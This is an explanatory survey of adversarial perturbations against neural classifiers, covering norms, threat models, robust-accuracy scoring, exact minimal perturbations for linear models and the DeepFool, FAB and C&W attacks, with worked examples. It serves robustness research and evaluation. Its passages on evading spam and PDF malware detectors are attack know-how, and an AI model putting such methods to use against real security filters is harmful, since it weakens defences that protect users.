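# Minimal-norm perturbations and gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural classifiers

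## Adversarial perturbations and how attacks are scored

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier's answer wrong. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too slight to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label. The attacker computes the change from the network itself, usually with the same calculus used to train it, rather than adding random noise. Such an attack changes only the input, at the moment of use. Tampering with the training data (poisoning) is a separate subject.

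One reason to study adversarial attacks is that spam and malware filters face real adversaries. Another is that a deliberate search finds failures that ordinary testing misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

### Scores, margins and gradients

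A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and −1.0 for "truck". The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 4.1 − 3.2 = 0.9. A negative margin means the prediction is wrong, so the attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

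Training relies on a different number, the loss, which is large when the network does badly on an example. The usual loss is cross-entropy. To compute it, one exponentiates each score, divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results behave like probabilities, and takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The cat picture has a probability of 0.71 for "cat", so its loss is 0.35.

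Loss and margin usually move together, but not always. With ten classes, an input can have a loss of nearly 2.3 and still be classified correctly, if all ten scores are almost tied and the correct one is slightly higher than the rest. Another input can have a loss barely above 0.69 and be misclassified, if only two classes have non-negligible probability and the wrong one scores slightly higher. Maximising the loss is therefore an imperfect but usually good proxy for causing a misclassification.

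The gradient of the loss lists its rate of change with respect to each variable. During training, the developer keeps the data fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead changes the input to raise the loss, leaving the weights fixed. Both use the chain rule to compute the gradient, but the attacker applies it all the way back to the pixels.

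For a linear score w·x + b the input gradient is just w, whatever the input. For a small neural network, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, wrote it out in full. Their network has two classes, one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here hₖ is the activation of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at g = 0.999. The gradient of g therefore nearly vanishes when g is very close to 0 or 1, which leaves a gradient-based attack with little signal to follow.

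### Measuring the size of a change

Attack research mostly uses four measures of a perturbation's size. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes to the individual input values. Image researchers usually scale pixel values from the range 0–255 to 0–1, so a change of 8/255 is eight brightness levels. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 8/255 in all 3,072 values | One pixel from black to white |
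|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many values change | 2 | 3,072 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.031 | 1 |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation does not double it, but everyone calls it one.)

The faint change has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, almost exactly the same as turning a single black pixel white. In ℓ∞, however, the single-pixel change is about thirty times larger. The norm therefore determines which changes count as small. An ℓ1 limit favours large changes to a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise, while an ℓ∞ limit favours slight changes to all of them. The ℓ2 length also grows with image size. The same 8/255 change across a 224×224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 12.2, so an ℓ2 limit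 from one dataset means little on another with images of a different size.

### Two problems and one curve

Take an input x with correct label y. The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest change that alters the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the answer at x + δ not being y.

The fixed-budget problem starts from a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and is to find the most damaging change within it:

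maximise the loss at x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Both formulations require every value of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, treats them as two ways to balance the size of the perturbation against the confidence of the error, because a confident misclassification usually requires a larger perturbation than a marginal one.

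Solving the minimum-norm problem for a test input shows whether an attacker can succeed on that input at any given budget. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the answer wrong, with d(x) = 0 if it is already wrong. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which introduced an early minimum-norm attack, calls the ℓ2 version of this distance the robustness of the classifier at x. A successful perturbation of size at most ε exists exactly when d(x) ≤ ε, so the share of inputs that survive the worst attack at budget ε is the share with d(x) > ε.

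Suppose a minimal-norm attack finds ℓ∞ distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for five images. Accuracy is then 80% with no attack, 60% at a budget of 0.01, 40% at both 0.02 and 8/255 (about 0.031), 20% at 0.05, and zero from 0.09 onwards. A fixed-budget attack at 8/255 would have produced only one point on this curve of accuracy against budget.

A real attack either finds some successful perturbation, whose size may exceed d(x), or finds none. Researchers report robust accuracy as the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. No successful perturbation is smaller than d(x), so the reported value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at every budget.

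Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attack produces a wrong answer within the budget. Cinà and colleagues count all test inputs, so attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) instead divides by the number of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify 45 of those, the success rate is 55% by the first method and 50% by the second, while robust accuracy is 45% either way.

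Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a real attacker will use the whole perturbation budget to get the most confident error available, and that average minimal distances give no worst-case bound. The second objection seems right, but it applies only to the average, since the individual distances are enough to draw the full curve of error rate against perturbation size. The more serious weakness is that a minimally perturbed example is misclassified with low confidence. It sits just across the decision boundary, so a slight adjustment of the classifier's threshold would undo the error.

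### What the attacker wants and knows

A success rate means little without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The budget and the norm set the capabilities. As for goals, an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. (Biggio and Roli write "error-generic" and "error-specific" for the same pair, and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.)

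The standard assumption about the attacker's knowledge is white-box access, which means the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public except a small, replaceable secret.

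Randomness can be kept secret even from a white-box attacker. If a classifier draws fresh random numbers for every query, the attacker knows their distribution but not the next draw. A single random vector added to every output would not stay secret, because the attacker could recover it by subtracting the bare model's output from the observed output.

### From spam filters to deep networks

The earliest attacks of this kind targeted spam filters rather than image classifiers. According to Biggio and Roli, Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter with a few edits, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. To keep the message readable, the spammer first changed the words to which the filter gave the largest weights.

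Many people then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files through. They guessed, wrongly, that the nonlinear transformation was protecting the detector. So few files got through because the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and nobody had yet built one for their detector.

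Biggio and colleagues built their attack by following the input gradient. They worked with 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each reduced to counts of keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to break the file. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.5%, the attack got past a linear classifier almost every time with 5 to 10 additions. Because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere, the attack kept raising the count of the highest-weighted keyword until it reached the cap, then moved on to the next. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 samples.

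In the same experiment, neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. The factor g(1 − g) made the gradient close to zero for most malicious files, so the descent stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction again, and the networks became much easier to evade. When a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial perturbations still exist, the condition is now called gradient masking.

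In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried to find out what image networks had learned by looking for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected a meaningful change, such as a different background or a reshaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. The networks were much less vulnerable to random noise. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under heavy random noise but fell to zero under small computed changes.

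### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, since anyone can check the perturbation, but a failed attack is inconclusive. A classifier is robust at x only if no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. With integer brightness levels and a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, which gives at most about 10^3780 possible images, and an attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. It may fail because no perturbation within the budget changes the answer, or because it stalled in a flat region, as the PDF attack did. The success rate is the same in both cases.

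For this reason Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against the particular defence under test. Existing attacks with default settings were designed with earlier defences in mind, and may do badly against a new one even if it is not robust. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard fixed-budget attack, run by an attacker unaware of the defence. Accuracy was 68.25% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255. *DRIFT* rightly describes these numbers as an upper bound on robustness and reports adaptive attacks separately.

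### What a norm budget leaves out

The mathematical problem studied in this field is simpler than the security threat it represents. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that papers on defences have mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. A malware author, for example, needs an altered file to run and do harm, but does not need it to resemble the original, and many attackers do not start from an original input at all.

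The norm of a perturbation is also a poor predictor of whether people will notice it. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount, yet the image looks the same to a viewer. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure how a classifier handles that shift, a rotation or a change of lighting.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a classifier robust to norm-bounded attacks may not be robust to realistic ones, but hold that a classifier that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. That inference is sound when the realistic attacker can do everything the norm-bounded attacker can, as someone uploading an image file to a website can. It is weaker when the attacker cannot set the input values directly. Someone holding a printed sign in front of a camera cannot set each pixel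 to within one brightness level, and the PDF attacker could only add to the file.

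## The smallest perturbation for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the minimum-norm problem has an exact solution that fits on one line. Take two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and the sign of f(x) decides the class. The points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in more. The attacker wants the shortest route from x to that boundary. (A score of exactly zero is a tie, so in practice the attacker goes very slightly further.)

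As a running example, let w = (3, 4), b = −2 and x = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 + 4·1 − 2 = 8, and the attacker must reduce it to zero.

### The ℓ2 solution

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so it reaches the boundary when w·δ = −f(x). Any δ splits into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles has no effect on the score and only makes δ longer, so the shortest δ is a multiple of w. Writing it as t·w gives t‖w‖₂² = −f(x), and therefore

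r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

The length of r is |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and x + r is the orthogonal projection of x onto the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool on this formula. In the example, ‖w‖₂ = 5, so r = −(8/25)·(3, 4) = (−0.96, −1.28), with length 1.6. The new point is (1.04, −0.28), and its score is 3.12 − 1.12 − 2 = 0.

Dividing the score by ‖w‖₂ makes the distance independent of the scale of w and b. Multiplying both by 10 would raise the score to 80 and lower the loss, but the boundary would not move and the distance would still be 1.6. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, write the relation as score = ‖w‖₂ × distance. A high score is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the size of the weights is also known.

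### Other norms

The argument from right angles works only for ℓ2. For the other norms the tool is Hölder's inequality, which holds for any two vectors:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1.

(With 1/∞ read as 0, p = 1 goes with q = ∞ and the other way round.) Here ‖w‖_q is the dual norm, the most that a perturbation of unit size can change the score. Any δ that reaches the boundary has |w·δ| = |f(x)|. Substituting this into the inequality and dividing gives

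‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

So no perturbation that reaches the boundary can be smaller than |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. To prove that this lower bound is the distance to the boundary, we still need a perturbation of exactly that size that reaches the boundary.

The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any value, so the attacker changes every value by the same amount, each in the direction that moves f(x) toward zero. This gives δ = −(f(x)/‖w‖₁) sign(w). In ℓ1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm whichever value it is applied to, so the attacker changes only the value whose weight is largest in absolute value. If that is value i, it changes by −f(x)/wᵢ.

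| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Perturbation | New point | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (0, −2) | (2, −1) | 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28) | (1.04, −0.28) | 3.12 − 1.12 − 2 = 0 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (−8/7, −8/7) | (6/7, −1/7) | 18/7 − 4/7 − 2 = 0 |

For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, one formula does the job:

δᵢ = −f(x) · sign(wᵢ) |wᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q.

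Multiplying each component by wᵢ and summing gives −f(x), as required, and the perturbation's ℓp norm is |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. At p = 2, the perturbation reduces to r. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the largest weight dominates, which produces the one-value solution. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state their version for p ≥ 1, but q = p/(p − 1) is undefined at p = 1, so ℓ1 needs its own rule.

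### Several classes

With several classes, each class k has its own linear score, fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ. Suppose the classifier assigns x to class c. Class k draws level with c where f_c − fₖ = 0, and this difference is itself a linear score, with weights w_c − wₖ. The distance to that boundary is therefore

(f_c(x) − fₖ(x)) / ‖w_c − wₖ‖_q.

The region where the classifier predicts c is a convex polyhedron containing x, and each face lies on the boundary between c and a rival class. The attacker computes the fraction for every rival, picks the rival with the smallest, and applies the two-class formula to c and that rival. The closest point on the nearest hyperplane is always on the polyhedron's surface, because a straight path from x to a point outside would first cross another rival's boundary, and that boundary would be nearer.

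The nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails class c by 1 and their weight vectors differ by a vector of norm 0.5. The boundary between them is at distance 1/0.5 = 2. Suppose also that the third-placed class trails by 3, but its weight vector differs from that of class c by a vector of norm 3. Its boundary is at distance 3/3 = 1. The third-placed class has a gap three times as large, but the gap closes six times as fast when the input moves straight toward the boundary. The margin, which is the score gap to the runner-up, therefore does not determine the distance to the nearest boundary.

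The nearest class can also depend on the norm. Suppose one class scores 5 below the predicted class, with a weight difference of (5, 0), and another scores 6 below, with a weight difference of (3, 4). The distances are 1 and 1.2 in ℓ2, so the first class is nearer, but 1 and 6/7 in ℓ∞, so the second is nearer.

The same inequality gives a guarantee for nonlinear classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replace w_c − wₖ with the difference between the gradients of the two scores, and take the maximum dual norm of this difference over a ball of radius R around x. Class k cannot overtake class c within a distance equal to the score gap divided by that maximum, or within R if R is smaller. For a linear classifier the gradients are constant, so the guarantee equals the exact distance once R is large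 enough. For a neural network it is a lower bound on the exact distance, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Bounding the gradient difference over a whole ball is difficult, and Hein and Andriushchenko did so for networks with one hidden layer.

### How small changes add up

The ℓ∞ formula explains why a faint change can have a large effect. If each of n input values changes by ε, with signs chosen so that all the contributions to the score add up, the score changes by ε‖w‖₁, or εmn where m is the average size of a weight. For a colour image with 3,072 values, weights all of size 0.01, and ε = 8/255, this shift is about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.017. The ratio is √3,072, or about 55, and it grows with the number of inputs. A network can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under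 small computed changes.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) extended this arithmetic to neural networks, proposing that they are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers favour units that behave almost linearly because such units are easier to train, so a perturbation that defeats a linear model should also defeat a network. Szegedy's group had earlier suggested that adversarial inputs lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, and had attributed this to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks.

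Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after a sign-aligned change of 0.25 to each pixel. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation, |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, was therefore at most 0.25 for nearly every digit the model had classified correctly. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easily visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the digits.

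For deep networks the evidence is less direct. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, a deep network's scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also gave a shallow linear classifier images that had fooled a deep network. When both models were wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure fell to 54.3% when a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, replaced the linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain all of these shared errors. Two models that learned the same faint patterns from the same data would also tend to agree, whether or not they were linear.

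### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the argument from dimension accounts only for the denominator of the distance |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. If the score also grows with the number of pixels, the extra pixels do not make the classifier easier to fool. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation, added slight noise, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. For 99% of the test digits to be misclassified, the small images needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 and the large ones needed 31. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have more than 50 times as many pixels.

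Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the effect of an aligned change grows more slowly with the number of inputs d than Goodfellow and colleagues predicted. Developers usually start a network with random weights whose typical size shrinks like 1/√d, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. The effect then grows like d/√d = √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this rate for many standard architectures before training. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training, but it weakened as they penalised large gradients more heavily and eventually vanished.

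These two results are compatible. Random weights have no relation to the image, so as d grows, the score stays about the same size while the effect of a change aligned with the weights increases. The SVM was trained to distinguish a 3 from a 7, and enlarging the image increased the difference between the two digits' scores as much as it strengthened the attack. Higher dimension therefore makes a linear classifier easier to attack when its weights align poorly with the difference between the classes.

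Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. Each image is 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is either all black or all white. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. By the formulas, the boundary is then at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 and an ℓ2 distance of about 35, and the smallest change that reaches it turns the whole right half grey. A person would also call that image halfway between the classes. This example refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimension is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not the weaker claim, which Goodfellow and colleagues also make, that a linear model can have them.

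Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary lies close to the data because it has tilted. Suppose the first of two input values is −1 for one class and 1 for the other, while the second value is always 0. The weights (1, 0) separate the classes and put every point at distance 1 from the boundary. The weights (1, 10) give every point the same score, so accuracy on unperturbed data is also the same, but the distance falls to 1/√101, or about 0.1. The smallest perturbation now changes almost nothing except the second value, which never varies in the data.

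For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin show that the average signed ℓ2 distance to the boundary, counting misclassified points as negative, is

½ ‖j − i‖₂ cos θ,

where i and j are the average images of the two classes and θ is the angle between w and the line joining them. In one of their calculations the data vary a million times less (in variance) along the tilt direction than across it. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers. If the tilt direction is at right angles to the line between the class averages, the same tilt cuts the average distance by a factor of about six.

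They attribute the tilt to overfitting, since tilting the boundary can help it fit a few awkward training points. Penalizing large weights should then reduce the tilt. In SVMs trained on pairs of MNIST digits, a heavy penalty turned w towards the line between the class averages but increased training errors, while a light penalty let the boundary tilt. They also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten digits with a light and a heavy penalty. The heavy penalty lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and fooling that network took larger perturbations, which also made more sense to a human viewer.

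The tilting account is convincing for linear classifiers but only suggestive for deep ones. Tanay and Griffin report that the weight penalty helped less as their models became more nonlinear, and *The dimpled Manifold Model*, a later attempt to explain adversarial examples, notes that their mathematics covers only the linear case. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) only conjectures that training a network on attacked inputs removes the tilt. The linear explanation is still right that many small aligned changes add up, which is enough to make the linear formulas useful for attacking networks. Whether the changes add up to enough to alter the answer depends on where training has put the boundary.

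### When inputs must stay within limits

The formulas so far do not restrict pixel values to between 0 and 1. In digit images, where most pixels are already close to black or white, the formulas will often produce values outside this range.

Suppose both values in the running example must stay between 0 and 2. (Rescaling would turn this into the usual range of 0 to 1.) All three perturbations in the table make the second value negative, so none of them is allowed. Clipping an exact solution back into range always leaves the score short of zero, because every change in the solution pushes the score towards zero and clipping undoes part of that push. For example, clipping the ℓ2 solution (1.04, −0.28) gives (1.04, 0), whose score is 3.12 − 2 = 1.12, so the classifier's answer does not change.

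The correct problem is to find the nearest point that is on the hyperplane and also inside the box of allowed values. Call a value's *room* the distance it can move, in the direction that brings the score towards zero, before it reaches its limit. In the example the first value has room 2 and the second has room 1. The solution depends on the norm:

- **ℓ1:** use up the room of the value with the largest weight, then go on to the next largest. Lowering the second value by 1 takes 4 off the score, and lowering the first by 4/3 takes off the other 4.
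- **ℓ∞:** move every value by the same amount t, except that a value stops when its room runs out. At t = 1 the score has fallen by 7 and the second value stops. The first goes on alone to t = 4/3.
- **ℓ2:** move each value by λ|wᵢ|, again stopping where the room runs out. The second value stops at λ = 1/4, when the score has fallen by 6.25. The first continues until λ = 4/9, by which point it has moved 4/3.

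All three routes end at (2/3, 0), where the score is 2 − 2 = 0. They coincide because there are only two values and one of them reaches its limit every time. The distances rise from 2 to 7/3 in ℓ1, from 1.6 to 5/3 in ℓ2, and from 8/7 to 4/3 in ℓ∞.

Even with thousands of pixels, the attacker can find t or λ without increasing it in small steps. As t or λ grows, the fall in the score increases along straight segments, with a bend wherever a pixel value reaches the limit of its range. The attacker sorts the bends, finds the segment on which the fall reaches |f(x)|, and solves one linear equation there. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time grows like d log d, the rate that Hein and Andriushchenko established for all three norms.

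Sometimes there is no solution. With b = 1 instead of −2, the score at (2, 1) is 11 and the lowest score anywhere in the box is 1, at the corner (0, 0). No allowed input changes the predicted class, although the plain ℓ2 formula still gives a distance of 2.2. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, an attack that applies the box projection to networks. In such a case, FAB moves to that corner, which is as close to the boundary as the box permits. DeepFool instead projects first and clips afterwards.

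With several classes, the box may exclude the shortest perturbation to the nearest hyperplane but allow the shortest one to a more distant hyperplane, so the smallest fraction no longer reliably identifies the rival class that is easiest to reach. For a linear classifier, solving the box problem once for each rival class and keeping the smallest perturbation gives the exact answer.

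## Searching for the smallest perturbation of a neural network

No simple formula gives the distance from an input to a neural network's decision boundary. Near any given input, though, the network's scores change almost linearly, and their gradients give the weights of a linear classifier that approximates the network there. DeepFool, designed by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, computes the exact smallest perturbation that reaches this linear classifier's boundary, applies it, and repeats from the new point.

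### Linearise, project, repeat

Take two classes and a single score f whose sign decides the class. DeepFool starts at x₀ = x and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the score f(xᵢ) and its gradient ∇f(xᵢ).
2. Treat f as a linear score with weights ∇f(xᵢ), and compute the shortest ℓ2 step that brings it to zero: rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².
3. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ, and stop if f has changed sign.

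The perturbation is the sum of all the steps, multiplied at the end by 1.02. The extra 2% is necessary because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it.

As a simple example, suppose a classifier takes two input values, x and y, and computes the score f(x, y) = x² + 4y² − 4. The boundary is an ellipse 4 units wide and 2 units high, and f is positive outside it. At the starting point (2, 1), the score is 4 and the gradient, (2x, 8y), is (4, 8). The first step is therefore −(4/80)·(4, 8) = (−0.2, −0.4).

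| Steps taken | Point | Score | Distance from (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.447 |
| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.038 | 0.559 |
| 3 | (1.727, 0.504) | 0.0001 | 0.566 |

This score curves upwards, so the linear approximation underestimates it and every step stops slightly short of the decision boundary. Lengthening the total displacement by 2% moves the point to (1.722, 0.494), where the score is −0.058 and the predicted class has changed.

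With one input value, the step would be −f/f′, which is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With many input values, the single equation f = 0 has a surface of solutions, and each step goes to the nearest solution of the linearised equation. Optimisation researchers call this the normal flow method. The score column shows that it converges as fast as Newton's method usually does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were typically enough to fool a network. However, the solution it finds is not guaranteed to be the nearest one.

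With several classes, DeepFool applies the multiclass linear rule at each step, using gradients in place of the weights. It recomputes the distance to the linearised boundary with every other class at each new point, so the nearest boundary can change between steps. For other norms, the attacker substitutes the corresponding linear formulas. The main drawback is that each step needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

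### Why the greedy path is too long

The point on the ellipse nearest to (2, 1) is about (1.665, 0.554), at a distance of 0.558. DeepFool's path ends 0.566 from (2, 1), which is 1.5% too far even before the algorithm lengthens the perturbation in its last step.

At the boundary point nearest the original input, the line between the two must meet the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise moving along the boundary would shorten it. The total displacement must therefore be parallel to the gradient at the end point. Each DeepFool step is parallel to the gradient at the point where that step began, and the gradient changes direction as the point moves. In the example, the displacement and the gradient at DeepFool's end point are about 12 degrees apart. DeepFool does not use the original input after the first step, so it does not correct this error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that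 the algorithm is greedy and may not converge to the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool was a large improvement in 2015. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient. They divided the ℓ2 length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged this ratio over the test images.

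| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not tested |

(CIFAR-10 is a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet is a set of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The times are per image, on a laptop processor for CIFAR-10 and a graphics card for ImageNet.)

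The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single ε for all images, the smallest that caused 90% of them to be misclassified, so most images received a larger change than they needed. FGSM is also better suited to the ℓ∞ norm than to ℓ2. When they measured the CIFAR-10 perturbations in ℓ∞, DeepFool's advantage fell from a factor of four or five to two or three. The comparison with the method from Szegedy's group is fairer because both methods look for a small ℓ2 change, and DeepFool's main advantage over that method was speed.

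### Pulling the search back towards the original input

FAB, the attack by Croce and Hein that projects within the allowed pixel range, keeps DeepFool's linearisation but brings the original input back into every step. It projects both the current point xᵢ and the original x onto the boundary linearised at xᵢ, and moves to a weighted average:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) P(xᵢ) + α P(x).

Here P is the projection, and α is the current point's distance to the linearised boundary divided by the sum of the two points' distances to it. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, α is capped at 0.1.

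The second step of the ellipse example shows why this helps. Projecting the current point (1.8, 0.6) gives DeepFool's next point, (1.732, 0.509). Projecting the original point (2, 1) onto the same line gives (1.668, 0.557), which is almost exactly the true nearest point. The original point's projection gets only a small weight because moving all the way to it would be risky in general: the linear approximation is reliable only near the current point, and the original may be far away.

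DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, while FAB keeps looking for closer ones. Each time FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves that point a tenth of the way back towards the original and resumes the search. It also overshoots slightly at each step, and at the end it uses three evaluations of the network to refine the best result along the straight line to the original. Croce and Hein added these changes to DeepFool in stages on an MNIST network trained on attacked images, and every addition lowered the measured robust accuracy.

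Like DeepFool, FAB has the further advantage that rescaling a network's scores does not change the attack's steps, which depend only on the ratio of score gaps to gradients. Rescaling can stall an attack on the cross-entropy loss, because when the scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient to zero.

Croce and Hein compared PGD and FAB on a CIFAR-10 network that another group had trained with a new loss function. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. After they divided the network's scores by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

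### Penalising the size of the change

A different approach is to minimise one function that combines the two aims, a wrong answer and a small change. Szegedy and colleagues minimised C‖δ‖₂ + log P(y | x + δ), where P(y | x + δ) is the network's probability for the correct class and the constant C sets the balance between the two terms. The logarithm has no lower limit, so it can outweigh the length term.

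Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack of 2017, usually written C&W, replaces the logarithm with the margin and stops rewarding the attacker once the answer is wrong by a chosen amount κ:

minimise ‖x̃ − x‖₂² + C · max(margin at x̃, −κ).

The attacker sets κ = 0 to find the smallest perturbation. A larger κ makes the network misclassify the input with higher confidence. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the C&W attack represents each one as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which lies in that range for every real number u. An ordinary gradient-based optimiser can then adjust u without projection or clipping.

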